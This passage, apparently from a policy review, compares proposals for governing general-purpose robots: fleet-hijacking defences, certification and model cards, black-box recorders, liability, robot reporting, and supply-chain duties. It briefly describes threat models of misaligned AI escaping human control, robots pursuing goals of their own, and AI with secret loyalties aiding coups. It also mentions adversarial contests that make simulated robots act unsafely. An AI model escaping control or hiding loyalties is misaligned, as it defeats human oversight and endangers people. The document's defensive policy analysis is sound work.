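Speed also matters, because a robot moving at speed *v* travels *v* × *t* before somebody stops it, where *t* is the time that person takes to notice and respond. If the robot moves at half a metre per second and the person takes four seconds, it travels two metres, enough to cross a small bedroom and knock someone over. A lower speed limit would make the robot safer but would also slow down tasks such as delivering hot meals.

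The robot would charge and receive its updates in a locked staff room. It would accept wireless signals only from the carers' handsets and the call-bell system, which would also need good security. Transmitters could signal it to stay away from the medicine cupboard and the front door, but a hijacked robot might ignore them, so the home should also lock both. If the robot helped with lifting, its shutdown procedure would have to lower the resident before stopping the robot.

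Even with these limits, a hijacker could injure a resident, but a weak, slow robot behind a locked door would be of little use in a larger attack. If most care-home robots were limited in the same way, capturing thousands of them would give an attacker much less power than one would expect from their number.

### Certificates, black boxes and liability

Perlo and colleagues rely more on ordinary product regulation. Their five recommendations cover safety research, certification, industry standards, liability, and planning for economic and social change.

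Perlo and colleagues want national bodies to test robots before the public can use them. Each robot would come with a "model card" describing how its developers trained it, where it is meant to be used and how it performed in safety tests. Regulators could then make it illegal to use the robot anywhere else. A toy would face easier tests than a driverless limousine. Perlo and colleagues doubt that existing product laboratories, which usually check materials and locks, could do this testing, so they suggest a national laboratory or specialist private testers. A stricter option would be to allow only robots whose developers can prove quantitatively that they are safe, but researchers are still working out how to do that.

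They also want robots to carry "black boxes" that record what their sensors detected and, if possible, how the AI reasoned in the minutes before an accident. After a large attack, these records would help investigators work out whether the robots had malfunctioned, obeyed a hijacker or pursued a goal of their own, each of which would call for a different response. But the boxes would also create another store of private recordings that someone could steal.

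On liability, Perlo and colleagues point to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes a named organisation legally responsible while a vehicle drives itself. Robots need a similar rule because it is unclear who is to blame when one company's new model runs on another company's old hardware. Clear liability would give companies a good reason to prevent common accidents. It would work less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns and so has too little to lose from a disaster whose damages far exceed its assets.

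The economic recommendations include help for people who lose their jobs and taxes to prevent a few robot owners from gaining too much power. Perlo and colleagues admit that existing proposals of this kind are sparse and abstract. They also consider the objection that the market will reward safe robots, much as Apple has used privacy to sell phones, but they expect competition to push companies towards selling quickly instead. Fleet hijacking also weakens this objection, because many of its victims would never have bought a robot.

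### Counting robots and reporting incidents

A government can't plan well if it doesn't know how many robots there are or what they do. Liu proposes requiring large users and suppliers in the most affected industries to report regularly on their robots. The reports would cover each robot's model and version, the companies responsible for it, its site, tasks and working hours, and its effects on human workers. Companies would also have to report incidents to the authorities.

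Liu designed this system to protect workers, but it would also help defend against hijacking. Regular reports would show how many robots there are and roughly how many share a flaw, and fast incident reports could reduce the number an attacker reaches before the flaw is fixed. But a list of where all the robots are and what software they run would also be valuable to an attacker. Liu proposes access controls, though mainly to protect business secrets and workers' data.

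Liu also wants certain changes to trigger a response automatically. In his example of a warehouse company, officials would begin a review if robots' working hours rose by more than 20% in a year while human hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%, or if one platform controlled more than half of the automated work in a region. He chose these thresholds to illustrate the idea and hasn't tested them. After a trigger, workers might get advance notice and retraining, and a fund paid for by employers or a charge on robots would support people who lost income. The rule about a dominant platform could be adapted to security, since a region where one platform runs most of the robots has a dangerous shared weakness.

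Companies might manipulate their figures, so Liu recommends automatic records and outside checks. He also recommends lighter requirements for small trials. These proposals fit Collingridge's advice because a government can change a reporting form or a threshold far more easily than it can replace a million robots.

Vermeer and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly developers are combining robots with advanced AI. The beacons they propose could also provide a rough count of robots. Perlo and colleagues note that American drones already have to broadcast their identity and position, and suggest that similar rules could keep robots where they have permission to work.

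### Responsibility across the supply chain

One company may train an AI model, another put it in a robot, a third install the robot in a factory, and a fourth use it. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that all four will have to cooperate to manage the risk.

One proposal is to keep the safety tests on the model and add tests of the finished system. A company that makes a model much more capable by connecting it to other equipment is in the best position to test the result and should take some of the responsibility. The model's developer could help by explaining what its own tests covered and left out. It could also work with hardware manufacturers to learn how people will use the robots.

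Liu makes a similar proposal, in which each company's duties match the decisions it controls. Records would link every robot to its model version, parts and installer, much as some software companies list the components in their products. During a hijacking, officials could use these records to quickly find every make of robot that used a flawed model.

This would be hard to apply to open-weight models, which a robot maker can install without telling the developer. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that rules for organisations work poorly when responsibility is spread so widely. They also consider the objection that it is too early for new layers of governance, which could waste limited resources and turn into box-ticking. They reply that waiting until the existing approach has clearly failed would leave everyone unprepared. That is a good reason to study the options and run small trials,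 but a weaker reason to impose all the duties now.

### Training researchers and testing control

Regulators can enforce a requirement only if someone knows how to test for it, and few people have the necessary mix of skills. The Physical AI Safety Institute plans to train more of them through 12-week fellowships, which would provide a stipend, mentors, computing power and access to real robots. Possible research topics include the security of large fleets and monitors that detect when a robot is in a situation it can't handle.

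The Institute also aims to hold two workshops a year alongside major robotics conferences. Some would help researchers agree on priorities, and others would be contests. In one possible contest, teams would look for the smallest change to a camera image or an instruction that makes a simulated robot do something unsafe. A free online course would follow in 2027.

The Institute chose to train perhaps thirty people a year for work at companies and universities rather than set up its own laboratory, because it thinks training would achieve more. It will judge itself largely by how many new researchers enter the field. This is easy to count but doesn't measure whether robots have become safer, and some of the people it trains may end up making robots more capable. Still, training is inexpensive, and the skills would be useful even if all the arguments about catastrophe turned out to be wrong.

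Qin and colleagues propose tests for both single robots and fleets. The tests would check whether robots stay within their permissions, remain safe after a software update, and keep a complete record of what happened, as well as how quickly a person can take over. The results could show whether RAND's rules work in practice. For example, RAND's compulsory link for human controllers would be of little use if a robot took a minute to respond.

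### Exercises and international agreement

Scenario exercises would be among the cheapest forms of preparation, but Vermeer, Perlo, Liu and their colleagues don't propose them. Officials could spend a day responding to an imaginary attack in which one manufacturer's robots start behaving dangerously in five countries. They would have to decide who could order a shutdown, find out where the robots were, and arrange for people to take over any essential work the robots had been doing. Like the smallpox exercise Dark Winter, this might reveal problems that are worth fixing anyway. Somani and colleagues' work on emergency preparedness for loss of control of AI would be a useful starting point, but an exercise about robots would also need to include power companies, transport operators and robot makers.

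RAND's plan is for the United States, so it can protect other countries only indirectly, for example if manufacturers sell the same improved robot everywhere. Perlo and colleagues suggest that international bodies, including the OECD and the United Nations' new AI panel, address the social effects of robots. Liu would base legal duties on the country where a robot works, so that a foreign supplier couldn't escape them. Neither proposal is an agreement about catastrophe. A modest agreement might commit governments to warn each other about serious flaws and to help trace an attack before anyone retaliates, perhaps through the AI-incident channel that the US and China announced in September 2026.

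### Objections to early limits

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, argues that strict early limits would do more harm than good. He wrote it for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. He mainly criticises the precautionary principle, under which companies may not release a technology until they have shown that it is safe. He expects this to lead to higher prices, fewer jobs and fewer useful products. He also expects it to prevent people from learning through trial and error, as he thinks has already happened with nuclear power and advanced aircraft in the US.

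Thierer is even more critical of global controls. He expects many countries to refuse any ban on technology that their rivals are developing, and he worries that enforcement could require mass surveillance or cause conflict. The number of nuclear weapons fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, but he points out that nobody can say how much of the drop came from treaties and how much from the great cost of making the weapons. He prefers constant communication between governments, along with professional standards and informal agreements that are quick to revise.

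Thierer's argument about trial and error is strong for ordinary robot accidents, because a manufacturer can learn from a broken plate or even a broken arm. It is much weaker when one error can affect a million robots at once. Thierer accepts some precaution where harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, and gives "killer robots" as an example. He also notes that drones and other robotic weapons are physical objects that people can track, whereas computer code is hard to control. General-purpose robots are also physical objects that people can track, so his doubts about controlling AI software apply less to a limit on robot bodies.

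Vermeer and colleagues at RAND partly agree with him about the costs. They admit that a country would regret nearly all, and perhaps all, broad limits on robots' abilities, and they say that restricting the most capable robots would be the most effective protection but economically painful. They still think policymakers are unlikely to regret starting early. These views are compatible if starting early means setting up institutions, counting robots and requiring secure updates. A general ban on capable robots is harder to justify now, when there are so few of them and their benefits are still unknown.

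### Dangers without an adequate plan

Most of these proposals deal with hijacking. They would be much less useful against a ruler who wanted to govern by force. RAND's rules are designed to keep out unauthorised people, and a president or army chief may be authorised. A secure control link or a national shutdown channel could even help him. A ban on armed civilian robots wouldn't stop him either, since his robots would belong to the state.

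In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that auditors check them for secret loyalties, and that several independent institutions have access to the most capable AI. Governments could extend these ideas to robots, for instance by requiring more than one branch to approve changes to the software of police robots, though somebody would still have to stop a ruler from abolishing the requirement.

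No one has a real plan for self-sufficient AI. RAND's proposed limits on AGI in robots might delay it, but they work only while people can enforce them, and a misaligned AI that had escaped human control wouldn't obey the law. Any protection would have to be in place before then, perhaps by keeping people in essential jobs at power stations and chip factories. That would be expensive, and companies would want to know how long they had to keep doing it. Cotra's proposed count of the people AI still needs would at least show when the problem was becoming urgent.

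An industrial explosion gets the least attention. A RAND paper suggests a ban on fully automated production, but only of hazardous materials, and it also recommends expanding American robot manufacturing. Perlo and colleagues ask whether robots should be allowed to build other robots but don't answer. A simple ban on robots building robots wouldn't work because industrial arms already help make them, so a government would have to decide how much of the work robots could do.

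Reporting would also have to be faster than it is for most industries. If the number of robots doubled every year and the latest figures were 18 months old, there would be about 2.8 times as many robots as officials thought. Governments could begin by asking factories that make robots each month what share of their work robots do. Liu's proposed reports already include robots' working hours and tasks, so the form would need few changes.
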